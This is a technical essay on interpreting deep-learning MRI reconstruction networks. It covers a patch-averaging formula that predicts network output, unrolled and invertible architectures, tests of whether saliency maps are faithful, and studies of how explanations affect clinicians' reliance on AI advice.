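Every position in every training image now supplies a separate training example, which consists of a patch of the degraded image and the true value at its centre. The argument for the conditional mean applies again, with patches in place of whole images. For a network that receives the measurements directly as an image, the output at pixel m is

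Σ w(x, n) x[n], with w(x, n) proportional to exp(−‖y[patch m] − (Ax)[patch n]‖² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over every pixel n of every training image x, and the weights add up to 1, so each output pixel is a weighted average of training pixels. A training pixel gets more weight if its surroundings, after degradation, resemble the patch in the new scan. A more general version covers networks that receive a preliminary reconstruction, such as a zero-filled image, and adjusts the distances for how that reconstruction changes the noise.

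Nguyen and colleagues compare the result to non-local means, a 2005 denoising method that averages pixels with similar surroundings. Non-local means takes those pixels from the noisy image, whereas the formula takes them from the training set.

### An example with two training patches

In a simple example, each patch is three pixels in a row, and the training data contain only two patches, even tissue (2, 2, 2) and a bright spot (2, 8, 2). The task is to remove noise with σ = 2 from a new patch, (3, 6, 2). Its squared distance is 1 + 16 + 0 = 17 from the tissue and 1 + 4 + 0 = 5 from the spot. The weights are proportional to exp(−17/8) = 0.119 and exp(−5/8) = 0.535, or 18% and 82%. The formula returns 0.18 × 2 + 0.82 × 8 = 6.9 for the centre pixel.

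Now suppose σ is 1 and a patient has a faint spot, (2, 4, 2), which the scanner records without error. The squared distances are 4 and 16, so the even tissue gets more than 99% of the weight and the output is 2.01. The network has almost completely removed the spot, even though it did exactly what it was trained to do.

A real training set has millions of patches, and some of them will probably look like a faint spot. Having more patches helps less when measurements are missing, as with the missing pixel. Suppose 100 training patches look identical after zero-filling, and 98 have a true centre of 2 while the other two have 8. The formula returns (98 × 2 + 2 × 8) / 100 = 2.12 for all of them, so a rare lesion that leaves no trace in the zero-filled patch almost disappears.

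The formula can also trace a pixel to the training patches it came from. In tests on face images at low noise, Nguyen and colleagues found that one patch or a handful supplied 99% of the weight for a typical pixel. Neighbouring pixels often came from the same training image, so the result was a patchwork of pieces from different images. A radiologist who doubted a spot could in principle look up the training patients it came from, as long as the network followed the formula there.

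### How closely networks follow the formula

Comparing every patch with every training patch takes a lot of computing, so most tests used colour images of only 32 × 32 pixels, with 10,000 images in each training set. The images showed faces, clothing, or the objects and animals of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The tasks were to remove noise, sharpen a blurred image and fill in a missing 15 × 15 pixel square. Nguyen and colleagues trained a U-Net, a ResNet (a convolutional network whose blocks each add a correction to their input) and a PatchMLP, which processes one patch at a time without convolutions.

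They measured agreement between the network and the formula as the PSNR between their outputs, without reference to the true image. The U-Net with 5 × 5 patches agreed with the formula at about 25 dB or more at all noise levels, which means a typical difference of at most 5.6% of the intensity range. In their appendix, which covers more networks and patch sizes, they report lower agreement of more than 20 dB "in most cases", where 20 dB corresponds to a typical difference of 10%.

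They also tested ResNets with 11 × 11 patches on 128 × 128-pixel images, including fastMRI knee scans at 4x acceleration. They trained the MRI network on 4,865 single-coil slices. The table gives the agreement in decibels for the lowest and highest noise levels in each test.

| Task | Noise σ | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, removing noise | 0.05 | 30.1 | 25.0 |
| Faces, removing noise | 0.5 | 27.0 | 29.3 |
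| Faces, sharpening | 0.05 | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| Faces, sharpening | 0.5 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Knee MRI, 4x | 0.01 | 32.9 | 28.7 |
| Knee MRI, 4x | 0.3 | 32.4 | 30.4 |

A formula with no fitted weights comes impressively close to a network with millions of them, but an agreement of 28.7 dB may not be close enough for a radiologist, because one image could show a lesion that the other omits. This agreement means a mean squared difference of 10^(−2.87) = 0.00135 on a scale where the brightest value is 1, so the typical difference is the square root, 0.037, or about 3.7% of the intensity range. Over the 16,384 pixels of a slice, the squared differences add up to about 22. If only one image showed a lesion of 4 × 4 pixels that differs from its surroundings by half the range, the lesion would contribute 16 × 0.25 = 4, less than a fifth of the total. A fainter lesion, with a contrast of a tenth of the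 range, could cover more than an eighth of the slice before its contribution reached 22.

The MRI result also lacks a baseline, which is how closely the network's knee images agreed with the zero-filled ones. If that figure were also about 28 dB, the formula would explain little of what the network adds. In the experiment on children's brains that Kc and colleagues analysed, zero-filled images agreed with the reference at 27.7 dB. That experiment used different images and a different acceleration, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that two quite different pictures of the same anatomy can agree at nearly this level.

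### Unfamiliar images

On new images, the agreement was weakest at low noise. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the density of the training data. Training penalises a network only for errors on training inputs. Noise spreads each training example over a region of possible inputs, and when the noise is low, these regions are small and leave large gaps. Functions can differ in these gaps and still have practically the same training error. The formula gives one such function, while the network's output depends on its architecture and on how the training went. For new face images at σ = 0.05, the agreement fell steadily as the density fell. Larger patches widen the gaps, because an 11 × 11 pixel patch has 121 values to match in each colour, compared with 25 for a 5 × 5 patch.

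They also tested a distribution shift by giving CIFAR-10 photographs to a U-Net trained on faces and using the formula to predict its output from patches of faces. At high noise, the prediction and the output still agreed at more than 25 dB. At low noise, the agreement was about 3 dB lower than on new faces, so the squared difference was about twice as large. This suggests that the network reconstructs images from outside its training distribution largely from patches of its training images, which fits Lin and Heckel's finding that networks did better on test images that resembled some of their training images.

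The formula predicts the network's output least well on unfamiliar scans, where the usual test score also tells a hospital least. The density might serve as a warning, because software can compute it from the new measurements and the training images, but Nguyen and colleagues used it only to explain the disagreements. It would still miss a lesion in the null space, because such a lesion leaves every patch looking ordinary.

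Some of the disagreement seems to come from the network reconstructing images better than the formula. Nguyen and colleagues made a smoother version of the formula by averaging its results over small random changes to the input. In a test on faces, this version agreed with the network 1 to 3 dB better than the original formula did, and it was about 1 dB closer to the true images. Exactly minimizing the training error evidently doesn't give the best reconstruction of a new image, and networks may do better partly because they don't reach that minimum.

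### What the formula does not cover

A network's output can closely match the formula's and still be inaccurate. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the noise, the outputs of the U-Net and the formula both moved further from the true images but stayed close to each other. The formula erases the faint spot in the example, so a network that matched it perfectly would erase the spot too.

The formula applies to networks that Nguyen and colleagues modified to be strictly local. An ordinary U-Net combines information from distant parts of the image, and every round of the E2E-VarNet includes Fourier transforms, which connect each pixel to all the others. Reconstruction from regularly skipped lines needs this distant information because aliasing can place a copy of a structure half an image away from the original, too far for an 11 × 11 patch to contain both. The formula therefore describes simpler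 networks than those in clinical use.

The analysis also assumes training on squared error. The fastMRI U-Net was trained to minimise mean absolute error, for which the best output is the median of the candidates instead of their mean. For the 100 identical patches, the median is 2, so the output would lose even the faint trace of the rare lesion that the mean keeps. Nguyen and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

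The explanation is functional, not mechanistic. The U-Net, the ResNet and the PatchMLP gave similar outputs despite their different architectures, so the formula cannot describe the steps inside any one of them. The networks have about 4 million weights, while the training images contain some 31 million pixel values. A network denoised an image in about 4 milliseconds, and the formula, which looks through the training patches, took 0.7 seconds. A mechanistic explanation would have to describe how the network gets nearly the same result without that search.

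### Inside one MRI network

In *Unboxing the black-box of deep learning based reconstruction of undersampled MRIs*, Chatterjee, Das and colleagues (2023) examined ReconResNet, a network that removes undersampling artefacts from brain images. They wrote that there had been no significant research of this kind on reconstruction models and called their work a starting point.

Reconstruction networks are hard to explain partly because the usual explanation methods were made for classifiers. A classifier produces one number for each diagnosis, and a heatmap can show which input pixels raised or lowered it. A reconstruction has as many outputs as pixels. Chatterjee and colleagues used an automatic threshold to split the output into bright and dark pixels, then added up each group so that they could apply existing heatmap methods to the two sums. But such a heatmap explains the total brightness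 of a large region, which doctors don't ask about. The sum would stay the same if the network moved a bright spot from one side of the brain to the other.

Other tests targeted the layer in the middle of the network, where the image is most compressed. The team added noise to this layer and found that output quality held steady up to a certain noise level. They also switched off random fractions of the layer's feature maps, the internal images its filters produce. This comes closest to a mechanistic study because it intervenes on the network's parts, but switching off parts at random only measures how much damage the network tolerates. To learn what a part does, researchers would have to switch off that part alone and correctly predict which feature of the reconstruction changes, for example that the ghost copies return while the texture stays.

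The results from unusual inputs were more informative. The team drew circular lesions on brain images without tumours and simulated a fast scan. ReconResNet reconstructed bright lesions plausibly, but lesions close in brightness to the surrounding tissue came out too dark and were less prominent. This resembles what happened to the faint spot in the patch example, although the cause may be different. When the network received a picture of a flower, it reproduced the parts that looked like parts of a brain image and set most of the other pixels to zero. These examples do not provide error rates, and they again describe the network's output without explaining how the network computes it.

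### Unrolled networks

Researchers can also try to design networks that need less explaining afterwards. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) argues that the layers of unrolled networks "naturally inherit interpretability" from the algorithm they copy. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still contrasts black boxes designed by trial and error with "white box" networks derived by unrolling.

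This claim has support for the simplest unrolled networks. LISTA, introduced in 2010, unrolls an algorithm for sparse coding, which describes a signal as a sum of a few elements from a dictionary. Each layer only multiplies by matrices and sets small values to zero. *Learning to Optimize* (2021) lists several analyses of what LISTA learns. One relates its mechanism to a factorisation of a matrix built from the dictionary. Another shows how to calculate suitable weights directly. These analyses are close to mechanistic explanations because they describe the weights and explain why they work.

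*Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (2021) derives a mathematical relation between an unrolled network's training data and its reconstruction of a new image. In an experiment with a network trained on handwritten digits, the quantities in this relation showed that the network represented a CIFAR photograph badly. The explanation was useful here as a warning of distribution shift, although the shift from digits to photographs was very obvious.

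The analyses of LISTA do not apply to the E2E-VarNet, which has a whole U-Net in each round where LISTA has a simple threshold. Hauptmann and Öktem stress that training determines what an unrolled network computes, while unrolling determines how it does so. The original algorithm serves only as a blueprint and need not converge. Without further assumptions, adding rounds only increases the network's capacity, and Hauptmann and Öktem consider it a common mistake to claim that it brings the output closer to the image that the original algorithm would find.

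A single-pixel example shows why. Let y = x + e, where the signal x has energy 1 and the noise e has energy 0.25. Gradient descent on ½(z − y)², starting from z = 0, converges to z = y. Now unroll one round with a trainable step size θ, so that the output is θy. Training to minimise the squared distance to the true x gives θ = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. With two rounds that share one step size, the output is (1 − (1 − θ)²)y, and training gives θ = 0.55, so the output is again 0.8y. Adding more rounds and retraining does not bring the output any closer to y. The network's output is a more accurate estimate of x than y is, but a reader can no longer infer what the network computes from the original algorithm.

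Hauptmann and Öktem think unrolling may still help with interpretation if every round uses the same weights, because researchers can then compare the learned step with one that favours some kind of image. But the learned step is not guaranteed to correspond to any such preference unless the designer restricts the weights. The original variational networks, forerunners of the E2E-VarNet, used small sets of filters and learned response curves that researchers could inspect. Designers can replace these parts with larger networks such as U-Nets, which are more expressive but harder to interpret.

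With suitable restrictions, one can prove that the rounds converge to a fixed image. For one design, Hauptmann and Öktem give the condition

ε < 2μ / (ℓ − μ)

where ε limits how strongly the learned part of a round can respond to a change in its input, and μ and ℓ are the smallest and largest singular values of AᵀA, the forward model followed by its transpose. If the scanner skips measurements so that A has a null space, μ is zero. The condition then requires ε to be negative, which is impossible. Even where the condition can hold, the proof says only that the rounds settle on some image, not that the image is right.

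### Invertible networks

Arndt and Nickel (2024), in *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems*, took another route to provable behaviour. Their network imitates the measurement process, and software runs it backwards to reconstruct an image. The network is a chain of blocks, each of which computes

z = x − f(x)

where the designer limits f so that its output always changes by less than its input does. Under this limit, exactly one x belongs to each z, and repeating x ← z + f(x) finds it. For example, if f(x) = 0.5x and z = 3, the repetition starts at 0, goes through 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6. The check is 6 − 3 = 3.

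The limits on the blocks combine into one number L below 1, and a change in the data can change the reconstruction by at most 1/(1 − L) times as much. Arndt and Nickel tried L = 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, which give bounds of 20, 100 and 1,000. Image quality was best at 0.999, where the guarantee is weakest. A network with a bound of 1,000 is still stable in the mathematical sense, but the bound would permit the severe artefacts that Antun and colleagues found. The network may be much more stable than the bound guarantees.

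Arndt and Nickel tested the networks on greyscale photographs that they had blurred with either a fixed filter or a simulated diffusion process. They did not test MRI or CT. The invertible network performed about as well as a U-Net and clearly better than TV, but a similar network without the limits did best. Training the invertible network took six to seven days, compared with two hours for the U-Net.

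They also prove that the reconstruction converges to the true image as the noise disappears, provided that the difference between the learned and real measurement processes at that image shrinks faster than 1 − L. When measurements are missing, this condition cannot hold for all patients, because different images can produce identical measurements. The network's outputs for two such images are always at least (1 − L) times the distance between the images apart, so the learned process cannot be close enough to the real one for both, and the theorem can cover at most one of them.

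One can also run the network forwards and compare it with the known physics. Where the two differ, the network has learned to rely on something other than the data. Arndt and Nickel searched for small changes to an image that the real blurring almost removes but the learned blurring preserves. They found fine checkerboard patterns, mostly in smooth areas such as a plain background. They attribute this to smooth areas being easy to guess, so that the network needs little information from the measurements there and depends more on its prior. In a medical image, a small, faint lesion would also be easiest to lose in a smooth area.

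Arndt and Nickel used local linear analysis to see how the network treats individual pixels. Near any given input, a network behaves almost like a linear filter, and its derivatives give the filter's weights. They computed these filters for many pixels of the learned blurring process and sorted them into groups. The simulated diffusion spreads a pixel widely in smooth areas and much less at edges. The learned version spread it far less in smooth areas than the simulation did, and the difference grew with the noise in the training data. The average filters for edges and smooth areas showed the same pattern across the test images.

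The same analysis can be applied to a denoiser, as the patch formula illustrates. With σ = 1 and the two training patches (2, 2, 2) and (2, 8, 2), the derivative at the faint spot (2, 4, 2) is 0.09. Raising the centre of the input by 0.1 raises the output by only about 0.012, which indicates that the output there comes from the prior and hardly depends on the measurement. At (2, 5, 2), however, the derivative is 9. The filter for one patient can therefore differ greatly from the filter for the next, even if their scans differ only slightly, so the analysis has to be repeated for every image.

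## Experiments on whether explanations are accurate and help people

An explanation of a network, such as a heatmap or a formula, may be inaccurate. Even an accurate one may not help a doctor rely on the network when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers test accuracy with experiments on the network and usefulness with experiments on people, and an explanation can pass either test and fail the other. Nearly all the evidence concerns classifiers, which return a label such as "pneumonia", rather than networks that reconstruct images. Much of it concerns saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show the pixels that mattered most for the label.

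A saliency map is faithful if it marks what the network used, and plausible if it marks what a doctor would expect. Some networks detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map for such a network marks the drain, while a map that marks the lung looks more reassuring but hides the problem. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, points out that nobody can tell a merely plausible map from a faithful one by looking at it. The review cites a count of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning up to early 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one measured their quality formally.

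### Randomising the weights

One test of a saliency map's faithfulness is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which have no connection to the images. If a method gives much the same map in either case, it cannot be explaining what the original network learned.

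Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly the verdict's score responds to each pixel, changed substantially when random weights replaced the trained ones. So did Grad-CAM maps, which locate the internal features that raise the score. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients, gave nearly the same maps for random weights as for trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

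Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image, which can mislead, as a two-pixel classifier shows. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂ and the image is (9, 1). The gradient map is (3, 1) and the product is (27, 1). If we replace the weights with random values of −1 and 2, the gradient map becomes (−1, 2) and the product becomes (−9, 2). If the software displays only the size of each value, the first pixel stands out in both products because it is bright. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in a photograph of a bird, whose outline remained visible in such maps after they randomised several blocks of layers.

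Whether a method passes this test depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed on these images. Passing also doesn't mean that a method's maps can reveal a model's errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested Grad-CAM maps on chest X-rays. The maps changed almost completely when the weights changed, but they were poor at separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

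### Hiding what the map marks

If a map is faithful, removing the parts it marks as important should change the network's output. A deletion test removes patches of the image in order of their supposed importance and records the network's confidence after each step. The faster the confidence falls, the smaller the area under the confidence curve and the better the map. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a larger area is better.

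Removing a patch means replacing it with something else. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four replacement methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The numbers are areas under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes.

| How patches disappear | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
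|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark filling | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Very bright filling | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Network ignores the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With very dark filling, none of the three maps is much better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. No scan in the test set contains values that dark, so the filling probably disturbs the network wherever it appears. When the network ignores the missing patches instead, all three maps are clearly better than the random order. The filling can therefore determine whether a map appears to work at all, which matters more than the change in ranking that Poolpol and colleagues emphasise. The two best methods do change places, but the differences between them are well within the margins of error.

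In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. For MedGemma, they covered the 256 patches of a chest X-ray with grey, one at a time, measured how much this weakened the model's answer, and compared the results with the map of the model's attention. The correlation was −0.10, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect on its answers for a heatmap to explain.

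Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that two ordinary X-ray classifiers pass the tests that the vision-language models fail, but the classifiers' success looks modest. In the insertion test, one classifier's map gave an area of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. Sadanandan and Behzadan report the correlation with hidden patches only for the vision-language models, so it is unclear how the classifiers would do on the most direct test.

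### Radiologists' markings and new hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at the NIH, at Stanford and in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions each. For 520 findings at Stanford, they checked whether the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. The peak was inside the area for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the vision transformer. Other radiologists, who marked a single point for each finding, hit the area 88.8% of the time. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM falls furthest behind radiologists on small findings and those with complex shapes.

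A miss does not prove that the map is unfaithful, because the network may really have used the wrong part of the image. In that case the map might at least warn of an error. To find out, Chapagai and colleagues scored each map by how strongly it concentrates on the chest:

E = (share of the map inside the chest region) / (share of the image that this region covers)

A map with 80% of its weight in a region that covers half the image scores 1.6. They compared this score with the network's confidence, measured by how far its output exceeds the threshold for reporting a finding. The table shows how often a correct positive finding by the convolutional network scores higher than a false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

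| Hospital | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The map was useful only in Hanoi, and even there it was less informative than confidence. Combining the two did not help either. At the training hospital, among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the combined error detector learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi the opposite was true, and the detector did worse with the map than without it. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to a different mix of findings. A hospital would need to collect its own correct diagnoses to find out which pattern holds there, and it could use the same cases to measure the network's accuracy directly.

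For this type of network, the map's values add up to the score behind the verdict, apart from constants, before the software removes negative values. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the verdict lies, but it does not independently check the verdict. A confident false positive also rests on strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest too.

These experiments measure plausibility under distribution shift, and there is less evidence on faithfulness. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, MedGemma's correlation changed from −0.10 to +0.06 on X-rays from Hanoi. Covering the area that radiologists had marked clearly changed the answers of CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, on the Hanoi images but had no detectable effect on another dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents a method that gives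 more stable explanations on shifted images. Stability is not enough, though, because the maps from Guided Backpropagation remained stable even when everything the network had learned was removed.

### Right advice and wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A useful explanation would reduce this effect without making doctors reject correct advice.

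Average accuracy cannot show whether an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong. Suppose people accept 70% of right advice and reject 40% of wrong advice, and an explanation changes these figures to 75% and 30%. If the network is right in 90% of cases, the share of correct decisions rises from 67% to 70.5%. At a new hospital where the network is right in only 60% of cases, the same explanation lowers the share from 58% to 57%. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept any advice can therefore look helpful in a study but do harm after a distribution shift.

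In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered written dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported the model's answer and could change their own. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted the right answer in 76.9% of cases if they found a supporting source and 34.0% if they found none. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model and in 23 of 25 if none did.

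The difference is striking, but it is not between randomised groups. All the physicians saw sources, and those who already doubted their own answer may have judged the sources more generously. Also, a citation is evidence for an answer, not a description of how the model reached it.

Studies with medical images suggest a similar conclusion, though none of the reported figures isolates the effect of the explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. This drop combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations made accuracy worse, but they did not make clinicians notice the bias. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed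 33 physicians, 88% of whom considered it important that AI explain a diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice, but it is not a reliable safeguard. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without AI markings. When a scan had a false marking, inexperienced readers called it unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites similar results from dermatology, where explanations made lay people defer more to AI and experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. But very experienced readers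 in the mammogram study still lost nearly half their accuracy.

Experiments outside medicine can more easily separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate on average, but they did this by making people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. In a small study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations did not change accuracy when the AI was wrong and lowered it slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%, when the AI was right.

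Some evidence also favours explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, counts 34 studies that measured effects on clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 found an improvement and four found no significant change. However, most of the 34 compared results before and after clinicians received AI help, which does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's advice. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 4,302 lay people to no AI, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved participants' performance at classifying radiology reports as normal or abnormal. This result is a good reason not to dismiss explanations altogether, although lay people reading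 reports may need different help from radiologists reading images.

According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence, so asking them which kind of explanation helps more may not give the right answer.

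### Predicting what a network will do

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, claim to measure justified trust directly. They define it as the percentage of correctly classified images that a person expects the classifier to get right, plus the percentage of misclassified images that the person expects it to get wrong. In their test, however, a person sees a new image and has to name the class that the classifier will choose.

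CX-ToM explains an image classifier's decision by identifying the smallest set of visual features that would change it. For example, the classifier would label a goat as a sheep if the animal gained wool and lost its beard and horns. The software estimates what the user already understands and uses that estimate to choose the next comparison. Groups of 12 people without training in the field studied 25 photographs and were tested on eight more. They scored 21.4% without explanations, 29.2% with Grad-CAM and 72.1% with CX-ToM. Groups of five people with computer vision experience scored 28.1%, 39.1% and 74.5%, respectively. The improvement is large, but the groups were small and the researchers had removed poor explanations by hand.

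When a classifier labels photographs of animals, a person who can predict its label can usually tell whether that label is correct. For example, someone who expects it to call a goat a sheep knows it will be wrong. In medicine, the user usually does not know the right answer, so a doctor who can predict that a classifier will call a tumour benign has not learned whether the tumour is benign.

Someone can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is correct. For example, the two-pixel network returns half the recorded sum for each pixel, so anyone can predict its output perfectly, and would score 100% on the CX-ToM test, without knowing whether the patient's two pixels are really equal. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) treats predicting a model's output and deciding whether to accept it as separate tasks that need separate experiments.

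### When the output is the image

The tests of faithfulness would need changes for reconstruction. A map could show which k-space values influenced a chosen pixel, and researchers could randomise the network's weights to see whether the map changes. But in an unrolled network, the Fourier transform and the sampling mask don't depend on the weights, so even a faithful map might stay partly the same. Deleting the marked k-space values raises the same difficulty as filling in patches, because it creates a new sampling pattern. In Nagler and colleagues' experiment, a change of pattern alone made the E2E-VarNet do worse than zero-filling. Radiologists also cannot mark which k-space values a network should have used, as they can outline a tumour. A formula is easier to test because researchers can compare its output directly with the network's, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

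The results on human reliance probably apply in part to reconstruction, where the problem may be worse. A radiologist who doubts a classifier can look at the X-ray again, but a reconstruction network produces the image the radiologist would check. If the network has erased a lesion, the radiologist cannot find it by re-examining that image.

Missing measurements also limit what any explanation can reveal. Two patients with exactly the same measurements receive the same image and the same explanation, if the explanation is computed only from the network, its training data and the measurements. If the image is right for only one of them, the explanation cannot show which. It could still show both patients' doctors that a detail came from the training data and not from the scan. But at 4x acceleration the network fills in about three quarters of k-space for every patient, so a warning about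 everything it filled in would cover much of the fine detail in every image.

Whether a more selective warning would help radiologists is a question for an experiment. Davis and colleagues recommend comparing people who receive a model's output with people who also receive the explanation, and adding results for people and models working alone. Nobody can diagnose a patient from raw k-space, so a conventional reconstruction of the same data would have to replace the condition without the network. The experiment could run as follows:

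1. Collect complete scans of patients whose diagnosis a biopsy or another type of scan has confirmed. Take half from the hospital that supplied the training data and half from a new one.
2. Delete k-space lines, reconstruct the images with the network, and compare them with the complete scans to find erased and invented lesions.
3. Randomly give each radiologist the network's image alone, the image with its explanation, the image with an explanation from another patient, or a conventional reconstruction.
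4. Ask the radiologists to mark lesions and to decide whether to accept each image or order a complete scan.

The explanation from another patient serves as a control, because any extra picture might make readers more careful or more confident, whatever it shows. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar control, in which doctors received shuffled explanations without knowing they were shuffled. Another group could receive a predicted error map, since a simple confidence score outperformed saliency maps on chest X-rays.

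The main results would be the share of correct images that radiologists accept and the share of wrong images they reject, reported separately for each hospital. Detecting a rise in rejections from 40% to 60% with 80% probability requires about 95 independent readings of wrong images per group, and more if the same radiologists read many of them. This is feasible, since *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 radiologists and 2,020 assessments. If that many assessments were divided among four groups and 30% of the images were wrong, each group would have about 150 readings of wrong images. That is enough to compare the groups across all hospitals combined, but probably not within each hospital. Radiologists would probably become more suspicious than they are in practice because so many images would be wrong, so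 the experiment could show which aid works best but not how many errors readers would catch in a hospital.

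## Arguments over whether explanation justifies trust

An experiment of this kind could show whether an explanation helps radiologists at the hospitals that take part. It could not settle whether another hospital, with a scanner that nobody has tested, may rely on the network because someone can explain it. The case for saying yes has three steps:

1. Someone who knows how a system works can predict how it will behave in conditions that nobody has tested.
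2. Tests cannot cover all the conditions in which people will use the system.
3. An explanation can therefore justify trust that tests cannot.

Structural engineers reason this way about bridges. They don't have to load copies of a bridge until they collapse, because they can calculate whether it will hold from the strength of the steel and the weight of the traffic. But they need to know about the traffic as well as the bridge. Similarly, someone who could predict a network's output exactly would still need to know something about the patients to tell whether the output was right. The three steps omit this requirement, and much of the dispute is about it.

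### A classical algorithm with a proof

Classical reconstruction is the best example of trust that comes from understanding. Basis pursuit, a method related to total variation (TV), returns the image with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values among all the images that fit the data.

Suppose an image has three pixels in a row and the scanner records two sums, x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. Basis pursuit picks the image that fits these sums with the smallest total of absolute pixel values. If one pixel is bright and the other two are zero, it always finds the right image. Any other image that fits the data adds some nonzero amount u to the outer pixels and subtracts u from the middle one. This raises the total by |u| in each of the two dark pixels and lowers it by at most |u| in the bright one, so the other image's total is larger by at least |u|.

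This doesn't need to be tested on patients, because it holds for any brightness and position of the spot at every hospital whose scanner records these two sums, including new ones. The same reasoning also shows for which patients the method must fail. If the true image is (10, 0, 10), both sums are 10. The image (0, 10, 0) has the same sums but a smaller total, 10 instead of 20, so basis pursuit returns one spot in the middle instead of the patient's two spots at the edges.

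Analyzing the algorithm cannot show whether patients really have at most one bright pixel. Real anatomy only roughly satisfies the corresponding assumptions in the proof for TV. On the fastMRI knees, TV scored far below the E2E-VarNet, which has no such proof. A proof can justify trust only in what it covers, which may be less than a hospital needs.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it works is still uncertain. Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but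 clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. A trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer ended early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

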